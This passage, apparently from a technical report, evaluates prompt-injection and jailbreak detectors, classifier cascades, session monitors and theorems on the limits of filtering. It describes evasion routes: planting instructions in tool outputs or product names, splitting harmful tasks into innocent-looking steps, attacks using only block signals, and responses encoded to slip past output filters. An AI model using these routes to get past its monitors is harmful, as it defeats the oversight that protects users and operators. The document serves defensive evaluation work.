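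An exchange classifier avoids this by checking the reply together with the prompt. It scores the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it. If a user asks the support assistant about product compatibility, a reply containing a tool call to open a credential file makes little sense, even if the same call would be normal in another conversation.

In Anthropic's first version, the exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the separate prompt and reply classifiers it replaced. It may also recognise a scattered question only after the model has started to answer. If the model is an agent, the application has to wait for the classifier's verdict before running any tool call in the reply, or the warning may come too late.

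### Ensembles and cascades

An ensemble combines the scores of several detectors. Suppose a probe gives a text a hypothetical logit of 1.0 and a separate classifier gives it −2.0. With the weights from Anthropic's 2026 system, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, the combined logit is −0.35, which corresponds to a score of 0.41. That is below a threshold of 0.5, so the ensemble would not raise an alert. The probe alone would have scored the text 0.73 and raised one.

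Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. They also found that adding the probe stopped more attacks than adding a second classifier. CrowdStrike has also moved its malicious prompt detector to an ensemble of models. In a release note, Lapine describes the accuracy as improved but gives no figures.

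In a cascade, one detector screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a second that uses more compute. In an early Anthropic cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, with about 33% for the first stage and 10% for the second.

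The first stage can tolerate many false positives, since a flagged prompt only gets a closer look. Its threshold has to be low, because an attack it misses never reaches the second stage. The last stage can also be a person. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that a detector should pass cases it can't classify confidently to a more expensive model or to human review. For the shop, this could mean a prompt alert.

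### Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example of these methods in deployment. They target harmful topics, in particular chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they are unlikely to flag a web page containing instructions for an assistant to read a credential file.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers trained on data generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language. The constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote prompts and replies for each category. The researchers translated and paraphrased them, added known jailbreak techniques, and fine-tuned the classifiers on the results. One classifier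 read the prompt, and the other scored the reply at every token and stopped it if the score crossed a threshold.

Anthropic tested two versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. Outside testers attacked the first, a prototype, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions. The second, more practical version was not part of that test. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers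 produced one universal jailbreak.

The successor, published in January 2026, is a cascade in which a probe screens every conversation. When the probe's score is high enough, an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the conversation, and the final score combines both scores. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

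| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

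The clearest result is the saving in computation. Anthropic estimates the extra computing at roughly 1% of what the model itself uses, and the probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about 30% lower than that of the older design in the table, which refused 0.073% of real traffic. Anthropic describes the reduction as 87% because it compares the new rate with the original 0.38%. Two of the earlier designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic in the background. It covers everything the system flagged, so the share of harmless requests flagged could be lower.

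The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. At the cascade's earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about two serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be luck. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Testers in the bounty programme also found none in the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker only needs to see whether the system blocks each input.

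Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Amazon researchers still found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model by the end of June.

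The biology classifier began with an even wider margin and blocked almost every biology question, sending the user to a less capable model instead. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut diverted requests by about 85% in its tests. Neither announcement gives an overall refusal rate or computing cost, so the January paper is the better source for both.

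## How often are prompt detectors wrong?

ProtectAI v2, a freely available prompt-injection classifier from 2024, flags about one in 200 ordinary web pages, but it flags two out of three harmless records that a simulated customer-service agent retrieves. Liu measured both rates with the same model and threshold, so the difference comes entirely from the text. A detector's error rate therefore depends on the text it checks, and a published figure is useful only to a team whose traffic resembles the test data.

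### Fifteen detectors on the text that agents receive

Developers usually test detectors on collections of prompts, but an agent's detector mostly screens tool outputs, such as a list of transactions or a one-line confirmation. Liu built test sets of these outputs from two agent benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles email, travel, banking and workplace chat, while τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both include the tool calls that correctly complete each task. Liu ran those calls with no language model and no attacker, then recorded what the tools returned. Because there was no attacker, every alert on this text is a false positive, and nobody has to judge whether an output is harmless. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

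To create attacks, Liu planted instructions in AgentDojo's data, ran the same calls again, and counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean run. An earlier search for the planted text had labelled every output with one common attack as harmless, because AgentDojo reformats long passages. τ-bench has no built-in place for an attack, so Liu added instructions to product names, which marketplace sellers write themselves. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

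Harmless outputs far outnumber injected ones in real use, so Liu compared detectors at the threshold where each flags 1% of harmless text. These are eight of the seventeen systems tested, with false positives at the default threshold alongside:

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% | τ-bench attacks caught at 1% | BIPIA attacks caught at 1% |
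|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
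| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | not reported | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A team choosing a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which caught 95.1% of the injections in that benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector built for agents, caught 82.2% on AgentDojo and every attack on τ-bench, but only 37.7% on BIPIA. It is easy to rely too heavily on BIPIA. Liu cites a 2025 comparison in which Mozilla.ai relied on the benchmark's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

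The detectors' rankings differ even between the two agent benchmarks. Prismor scored 72.2% on AgentDojo but 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron scored 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench. Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For attacks caught, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the agent benchmarks. With fifteen detectors, neither figure is distinguishable from chance. Rankings by false positives were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks, so a detector that raises many false alarms on one agent's outputs will probably do so on another's.

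In an agent, those false alarms can be very disruptive. ProtectAI v2 has a 30.1% false-positive rate on AgentDojo. If the software drops flagged outputs or stops the task, that rate would stop 69.1% of tasks with no attacker present. Raising the threshold to bring the false-positive rate down to 1% leaves the detector catching one injection in 200. A test on ordinary prose would not have revealed the problem, because it flags only 1.2% of business emails.

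### What the training data explains

PIGuard's published training data helps explain its results. The data includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs, mostly complete emails, tables and code answers. It contains none of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test, so PIGuard had not memorised them. But BIPIA's training and test attacks were produced in the same way and inserted into the same kinds of document.

Liu planted 62 instructions in τ-bench product names and found that PIGuard's training data contained 53 of them, but only as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the outputs carrying one of the other nine, so training on an attack's wording had no visible benefit once the surrounding text changed.

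Horizon-Labs shows the reverse. Liu searched five public datasets behind it and found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks, but the datasets did contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses, the form an agent's detector has to handle. The search could find only exact copies, so it may have missed paraphrased attacks. The explanation is convincing for these two detectors, but the other developers don't publish enough data to check theirs.

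Formatting alone can change a detector's false-positive rate. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo records, PIGuard's false positives fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in the attacks caught. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text, and its false positives on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when Liu labelled the text as a tool result instead of "other". A team that sets this label wrongly could reject a usable detector. Even without field names, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

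Larger models acting as judges also make both kinds of mistake. Liu's two judges caught 54% to 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks. *SkillHarm* (2026) reports a test of more capable models on 200 recorded agent runs, in which the judge decided at each step whether to block the next action. For two kinds of attack, GPT-5.6 Terra missed only 4% and 12% of the successful attacks, but blocked 42% and 40% of the runs in which no attack succeeded. Sonnet 5 blocked fewer of those runs, 26% and 14%, but missed 36% and 44% of the successful attacks. All blocks on runs without a successful attack count as false, though some may have been reasonable responses to failed attempts.

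Liu's detection figures are probably higher than a team would get in production, because all the attacks come from public benchmarks and an attacker who studied a particular detector could evade it more often. Both agent benchmarks return tidy synthetic records. Real web pages and long documents are messier, which could raise or lower the false-positive rates. Liu also had to leave out commercial detectors available only as closed services, including Microsoft's Prompt Shields and CrowdStrike's AIDR.

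### False alarms on harmless text about security

Many harmless prompts discuss attacks, and detectors have particular trouble with them. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three detectors and tested them on this kind of text. Two were small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, fine-tuned on about 27,000 examples. The other scored single words and word pairs. On ordinary test prompts, all three looked excellent by a common measure called F1, which combines precision with the true-positive rate:

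F1 = 2 × precision × true-positive rate / (precision + true-positive rate)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. In the support assistant's ten invented lines of traffic, precision was 60% and the true-positive rate was 75%, so F1 was (2 × 0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. On Shire and Kim's ordinary test set, DeBERTa had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

Their difficult test set contains 1,472 harmless prompts about topics such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. They selected 872 from public collections by topic, without checking how any detector scored them, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. Two people independently reviewed a sample of 200 and disagreed only once about whether a prompt was harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa flagged 31.4% of the public prompts and 48.1% of those written to resemble attacks.

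Shire and Kim then tried thresholds from 0 to 1, with five training runs for each detector. No detector reached both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the difficult prompts at any threshold. On the public difficult prompts alone, the lowest false-positive rate that kept F1 at 0.95 or above averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-based detector and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

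Raising the threshold can't fix the false alarms because many of them have high scores. In one training run, DeBERTa scored 32% of the difficult prompts at 0.9 or more, so a threshold high enough to let them through would also let through many attacks. Temperature scaling made the scores better calibrated but didn't change the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5, because it doesn't move any score across 0.5.

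The cause is easiest to see in the word-based detector, because anyone can inspect its weights. Words such as "disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden" raise its score. It gave 0.72 to a request to explain why an override phrase is risky, and 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. Someone trying to secure the support assistant could easily send either request. The two language models may rely on similar cues, but Shire and Kim didn't test that directly.

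Extra training reduced false positives mainly on text similar to the added examples. Shire and Kim retrained the detectors with 419 additional harmless prompts containing security language. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. A developer who tested only on prompts written in-house would have missed the false positives that remained on public prompts.

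The benchmark also tests detectors on disguised attacks, specialist subjects and changes of format. The trained detectors caught over 96% of the disguised attacks, but their training data included similar disguises. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks in medical, legal and financial language but only 43.5% of those in programming language. When Shire and Kim wrapped difficult harmless prompts in JSON, a format that tools often return, DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of them.

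Of the existing detectors tested at their default settings, ProtectAI v2 flagged 8.3% of the difficult public prompts and 41.0% of the written ones, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10.2% and 22.3%. Prompt Guard 2 caught only 36.9% of attacks in the ordinary test set. It did much better on Liu's agent outputs, where it caught more than half the attacks with almost no false alarms.

Detectors for harmful topics can similarly flag harmless prompts. Lek and colleagues tested guard models on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them, the largest Qwen3Guard model flagged 20%, and their own LLaDA-Guard flagged 12%. Llama Guard 3 flagged 5%, but was less accurate than those models on ordinary mixtures of safe and unsafe text.

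These rates come from stress tests and don't predict how often the detectors would be wrong on ordinary traffic. Suppose one in 100 harmless messages to the shop resembled the difficult public prompts, and the rest resembled Shire and Kim's ordinary ones. DeBERTa would flag about 1.5% of harmless messages. At a security company's help desk, where half the messages might be about attacks, it would flag about 16%. Shire and Kim tested only single English messages, so this calculation would be unreliable for long conversations or customers writing in Portuguese.

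### Detection when few false alarms are acceptable

Akinrele and Gowda measured how many attacks detectors catch when the false-positive rate is capped at 1%, 5% or 10%. They trained several kinds of detector on 694 prompts, repeating the training with three splits of the data, and tested them on prompts from the same sources and from three outside collections. They also tested LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit whose injection scanner uses ProtectAI v2.

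| Test prompts | DeBERTa at 1% | DeBERTa at 5% | DeBERTa at 10% | LLM Guard at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same sources as the training data | 74% | 94% | 97% | 27% |
| Harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions | 34% | 52% | 59% | 21% |
| Injections mixed with NotInject's harmless lookalikes | 35% | 60% | 64% | 0.3% |
| A larger collection of typical injections | 10% | 29% | 45% | 33% |

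At a 1% false-positive rate, DeBERTa caught 74% of attacks from familiar sources but only 10% of those in the larger injection collection. LLM Guard did better on that collection but caught none of the lookalike attacks at the 1% rate. Which detector did best also depended on the measure. On the lookalikes, a simple word-based detector had the best F1, averaged over harmful and harmless prompts, but DeBERTa caught more attacks at the 1% rate.

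Some of these numbers are less precise than they look. The familiar test set has only about 40 harmless prompts, so one false alarm is a rate of 2.5%, and the 1% column describes a threshold with no false alarms. DeBERTa's 60% on the lookalikes is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. Also, a training set of 694 examples is small for a detector that has to handle unfamiliar attacks, so a commercial developer with more data might do better.

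The drop on unfamiliar data also occurred in another experiment. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gathered 18 datasets with 105,000 examples and tested detectors on datasets left out of their training. According to Liu, the detectors separated attacks from harmless text less well than in the usual test, where training and test examples come from the same datasets.

### How errors accumulate over a task

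False alarms add up over the outputs of a task, as they do over the segments of a long document. If each harmless output has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with 20 such outputs is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A service that ran 1,000 of these tasks a day would produce about 200 false alarms across about 180 tasks, and those tasks might fail if a guardrail blocked the flagged text.

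Liu's measurements roughly follow this formula. AgentDojo tasks average about 3.5 outputs, so ProtectAI v2's false-positive rate of 30.1% per output should cause at least one false alarm in about 71% of tasks. Liu measured 69.1%. On τ-bench, the formula predicts 92% and Liu measured 80.3%. False positives are only approximately independent, because a record format that triggers a detector once may trigger it repeatedly in the same task. Tasks also vary in length.

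Even a very good detector can raise false alarms often in long tasks. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of harmless τ-bench outputs. The tasks averaged just over two outputs each, and 1.6% of them had a false alarm. At the same rate per output, a detector would raise a false alarm in about 13% of tasks where the agent reads 20 outputs. To keep that below 1%, it could flag no more than about one harmless output in 2,000.

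Missed attacks add up too, but they are a bigger problem for blocking than for alerting. Suppose an attacker plants five injections in pages that the support assistant reads, and a detector has an independent 82.2% chance of catching each one, the rate Horizon-Labs achieved on AgentDojo. The chance that at least one gets through is about 62%, which is poor for a guardrail. But the chance that the detector misses all five is about one in 5,600, so the security team would almost certainly get an alert. In practice, the injections would probably share some wording, so a detector that missed one would be more likely to miss the others.

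### What vendors' accuracy claims leave out

LiteLLM's *CrowdStrike AIDR*, a guide to setting up the product with LiteLLM's model gateway, says AIDR detects prompt injection "with over 99% efficacy". The guide doesn't define efficacy or give the test set, the threshold or the false-positive rate. Efficacy could mean the share of attacks caught, which would be 100% for a detector that flagged every prompt, or overall accuracy, which would be 99% for a detector that flagged nothing if one prompt in 100 were an attack. CrowdStrike may have strong evidence for the claim, but a customer can't compare it with Liu's figures or estimate how many alerts to expect.

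Developers of freely available detectors often leave similar gaps. Shire and Kim note that the published descriptions of ProtectAI v2 and another injection classifier, DeBERTa-PI, report results on private test sets, so outsiders can't check them. Customers can at least run these models on their own data. In Shire and Kim's tests, DeBERTa-PI flagged 80% of the difficult harmless prompts.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to keep customer-facing agents within their intended functions. On the researchers' own benchmark, the system was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 85.7% for a general language-model guardrail, and it wrongly approved 4.7% of the interactions it should have rejected. The abstract describes the rate of false blocks in production only as "very low". The evaluation covers malicious users but excludes indirect injection,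 so its figures provide little evidence of how well the system would catch a web page containing instructions for the support assistant to read a credential file.

### Testing a detector on a team's own traffic

A team can use Liu's method with its own agent by running typical tasks in a test environment that contains no text from outsiders, recording every tool output, and counting the detector's alerts per output and per task. The team should keep each record in exactly the format the detector will receive in production.

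Test data won't include everything that customers send, so Pal and colleagues first run their guardrail on production traffic in shadow mode, which enforces nothing, like CrowdStrike's Report Only Mode. Since production traffic may contain real attacks, someone would have to read the alerts to see which are false, and also read a sample of the text that raised none. Messages about phishing and account security are worth counting separately, because they may be too rare to affect the overall rate.

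Confirming a low error rate takes many examples. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless outputs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Horizon-Labs raised none on 339 AgentDojo outputs, so its true rate could be nearly 0.9%. Showing that a detector wrongly flags no more than one harmless output in 2,000 would take about 6,000 such outputs with no false alarms. The team should also choose the threshold on one batch of traffic and measure errors on a later batch.

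To test with attacks, the team can plant instructions wherever a stranger can write, such as product reviews, support tickets and attachments, then compare the outputs with a clean run. The instructions should have different aims. In Liu's BIPIA tests, injections that asked for an unrelated harmless task were the hardest to catch, and no system except PIGuard caught more than 39% of them. The team should also ask what the developer trained the detector on, because a high score on a public benchmark means little if the training data included similar examples.

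Developers need to retest a detector on harmless traffic whenever they retrain it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers retrained a detector on their own attack pages, which used deceptive pop-ups. Successful attacks fell from 91.5% to zero on one web agent and from 87.0% to zero on another. But on pages with legitimate notices in place of the malicious pop-ups, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on the first agent and 76.7% on the second.

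## What can a check before the model not catch?

A prompt detector that runs before the model can use only the prompt's text. Better training would prevent some of its mistakes, but others are unavoidable because the same text can appear in an attack or in ordinary work.

### What training can and can't fix

Many of the errors in the previous section are fixable. For example, a developer can improve a detector for agents by training it on tool outputs. When Liu gave the Sheltron detector the user's request along with the tool output, its false-positive rate on harmless τ-bench outputs rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe that use, and a version trained on requests might do much better. Attackers who adapt to a detector lower its detection rate.

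Training can't help when an attack and a harmless case give the detector identical input. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove this for an agent deciding whether to act. Suppose the agent has exactly the same information in two situations, but the action is legitimate in one and serves an attacker in the other. If the agent acts with probability *p*, then:

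P(attack carried out) + P(legitimate action blocked) = p + (1 − p) = 1

A detector that flags a particular text 30% of the time misses 70% of the attacks that use that text and blocks 30% of the legitimate requests that contain it. Changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other.

Whether a service has such pairs depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls. The theorem doesn't show that every service has them. If a trusted source tells the agent which situation it is in, the inputs differ and the theorem doesn't apply. In each of the four cases below, some further fact would distinguish the attack from its harmless counterpart, but that fact isn't available to a check on the prompt.

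### Four harmless-looking prompts

Wiz's article *AI Runtime Threat Detection* illustrates the limits of guardrails with an engineer who asks an agent to fetch a setup script and run it. The prompt may look benign, while the script steals data or gives an attacker remote control of the machine. A guardrail that allows all such requests misses the attack, but blocking them all stops legitimate work. Wiz is a cloud security company that sells monitoring of what happens after the prompt, so the example suits its business. The reasoning is still sound, because the danger is in a file that the prompt only points to, and the file's owner can change it after the check.

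Reading the instructions around a script may not reveal whether it is malicious either. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tested whether detectors could find malicious instructions in software installation files, which normally contain shell commands, file paths and web addresses. Rule-based scanners flagged too many files to be usable. Language models used as classifiers raised few false alarms but missed most of the attacks. The researchers gave these models only a minimal prompt and expect a better one to catch more attacks but also flag more legitimate files.

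A check before the model can miss an instruction that arrives later. When a customer asks the support assistant whether two products work together, the page with the hidden instruction isn't part of the prompt yet. A service that checks only what users type will never examine that page, but one that checks every prompt will, because the tool output becomes part of the next prompt.

A prompt's text may not show whether the agent should obey it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, while the other merely said that an automated reply would be fine. They tested how well two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard told the emails apart, using AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless text. The two versions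 scored 0.43 and 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Training a detector on such emails could probably fix part of that failure by teaching it to recognise claims of authority. But some of those claims are true. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's examples, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that disregards every such statement will disregard real approvals, and the wording of the email can't show whether the department head approved the refund.

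A check before the model can miss **a scam spread over several requests**, because no single request reveals it. For example, someone asks the support assistant what the shop's delivery emails look like. Most people who ask this want to know whether a message they received is genuine, but a fraudster might want to copy the format as one part of a larger scam.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against companies and government agencies by breaking the work into "small, seemingly innocent tasks" that Claude would carry out without being told their purpose. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents a benchmark of 253 harmful agent tasks, such as data theft and invoice fraud, each divided into three to nine steps. Three guard models, shown the steps one at a time, labelled about 97% of them benign. That figure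 is partly a result of the benchmark's design, because the researchers wanted steps that would look harmless alone. It doesn't show how often real attackers manage to divide tasks this cleanly.

A detector that sees only the words of a prompt has to give it the same score whoever sends it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher may need the answer, and so may someone planning to make a virus more dangerous. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses a request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use, which could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief.

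### What the mathematics says

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between checking a text's form, such as whether it contains a listed word, and checking its meaning, such as whether it explains how to commit a crime. Checking meaning is especially hard when the text contains a program, because the check has to judge what the program would do. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no automated check can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

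Rice's theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts and computers are finite, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but they point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. The theorem also allows a check that is right about most programs, or one that blocks any program it can't judge. The shop could refuse all code sent to its support assistant and lose very little, but the maker of a coding agent couldn't.

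Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, treat prompt filtering as a problem in cryptography. Their main result makes these assumptions:

- Some prompts can make the model produce harmful output.
- Innocent prompts vary a great deal.
- The filter's developers can test the model by sending it prompts, but the deployed filter can't use the model's internals.
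- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are a cryptographic way to hide a message so that nobody can read it without first doing a set amount of computation.

Under these assumptions, for any source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for which no filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Any filter's true-positive rate would be almost the same as its false-positive rate, so a filter that flagged 1% of the innocent prompts would catch about 1% of the harmful ones.

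The proof only works if the filter is weaker than the model, so that the model can do enough computation to read the hidden message and the filter can't. It doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues point out that the operator could then use that filter in place of the model, and would also need some way to make sure the filter was safe. In practice, speed and cost keep filters small. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that adding a filter is much cheaper than retraining a model, especially when somebody finds a jailbreak after release.

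The theorem proves that there are models no fast filter can protect, which is a weaker claim than the "always" in Quanta's title. It doesn't prove that any model now on sale is one of them, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, and cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain in which attackers stole over $60 million through a flaw once regarded as a theoretical edge case. They also prove versions of the theorem for stronger filters, but in those the model cooperates with the attacker, which is a less likely problem for a shop.

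The theorem doesn't cover detectors that read the model's activations, such as the probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers, so it leaves open whether they are secure.

The theorem also doesn't cover how often an ordinary attacker gets past an ordinary detector. The attackers in Liu's tests used no cryptography, and many detectors still missed most of their injections. For most teams, those everyday misses matter more than the theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to the four harmless-looking prompts either, because they contain no hidden message that a more powerful filter could read.

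Vassilev, who works at NIST, uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to make a broader claim, which NIST summarises as showing that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The conclusion is plausible, but the proof supports it only loosely, because the statement that Vassilev shows a checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that would output a given prompt, not whether the prompt is dangerous. A checker that blocked everything would stop every dangerous prompt, so any useful limit has to account for the harmless prompts that a service must let through, as Ball and colleagues' theorem does.

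### What other checks add

Defenders can also check the model's responses, check whole sessions, screen every tool output, or accept some misses and try to make attacks expensive. None of these works equally well for all four cases:

| | Downloaded script | Later instruction | Split task | Same words, different user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check responses | Shows the command but not the script | Often helps, if the agent's action doesn't fit the request | Little help, as each response can look harmless | No help |
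| Check whole sessions | Helps only if the script's effects appear in the session | Helps if the monitor judges actions | Often helps within one account | Limited help, as users can invent a background |
| Screen every tool output | Helps only if the agent reads the script as text | Often helps, but can't verify claims | No help | No help |
| Raise the attacker's cost | Limits on the agent reduce the damage | New detectors catch known attacks | Extra accounts can be made costly | Identity checks deter some attackers |

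Checking responses helps most with the later instruction, because the resulting tool call often doesn't fit the customer's question. Ball and colleagues prove that output filters can also fail, even when they run for longer than the model, but their result concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as a complex business plan with a hidden damaging effect. They note that a filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise.

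Glukhov and colleagues find a different limit on checking responses. A model that follows instructions well can encode forbidden text so that only the recipient can decode it. Without information about what the recipient knows, any harmless-looking response might be forbidden text in disguise, so a perfectly strict filter would have to block everything. Real models make mistakes when encoding text, and real filters don't have to be perfectly strict, so the result limits what a filter can guarantee more than it predicts that filters will fail.

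Whole-session checks have better experimental support. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent transcripts, including split tasks, injections in tool outputs and harmless sessions. Results depended heavily on the question they asked the monitor. When they asked one model whether the tasks in a session added up to something harmful, its AUC was 0.96 on split tasks but 0.52 on injections, close to guessing. When they gave it the same history and asked about the agent's latest action, its AUC was 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on injections. The gap on injections is probably because an injected agent may do something harmful while the user's requests remain innocent.

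With a threshold that flagged at most 10% of harmless sessions, the action monitor caught 94% of split tasks and over 99% of injections. But at that threshold, a service with 1,000 harmless sessions a day could get as many as 100 false alarms daily.

The monitors were also poor at judging when a split task became harmful. Pramod and colleagues counted a first flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the attacker's goal. Monitors that judged actions had a well-timed first flag on only 33% to 50% of split tasks, and nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation. An early flag is less of a problem for a prompt alert, where an analyst can wait and watch, than for a guardrail, which would interrupt someone before the agent had done anything harmful.

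The same monitors often flagged sessions in which the agent refused to do anything harmful. With most of the models tested, they flagged 28% to 48% of the sessions in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives, but a security team might want to know about the attempt. Real sessions could be harder for the monitors, because one language model wrote all the agents' messages and most of the tool outputs in the benchmark, which also doesn't test deliberate attempts to evade a monitor.

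A session monitor also needs to see the whole session. Kothamasu and colleagues note that an attacker can split a task across several accounts, or use different models for different steps, so that no single history contains the whole task. Glukhov and colleagues make the same point about separate conversations, though they add that the attacker has to know how the pieces fit together. The shop could compare accounts that share a payment card or an address, but it couldn't see requests sent to another company's model.

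Conversation history is less useful for distinguishing between people who send the same prompt. A long conversation about vaccine research makes a question about viruses look more legitimate, but Wybitul notes that the user may have invented that background. Wybitul proposes that providers instead verify users, requiring an identity check for moderately risky topics and a professional certificate for the most dangerous ones. The identity check would cost less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

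Nobody has tested that scheme as a whole, and Wybitul acknowledges that it would link people's names to their questions and could exclude researchers whose countries don't issue the right certificates. Verifying who someone is also doesn't show what they intend to do. An employee who is allowed to ask a question can still misuse the answer, and so can someone who steals that employee's password.

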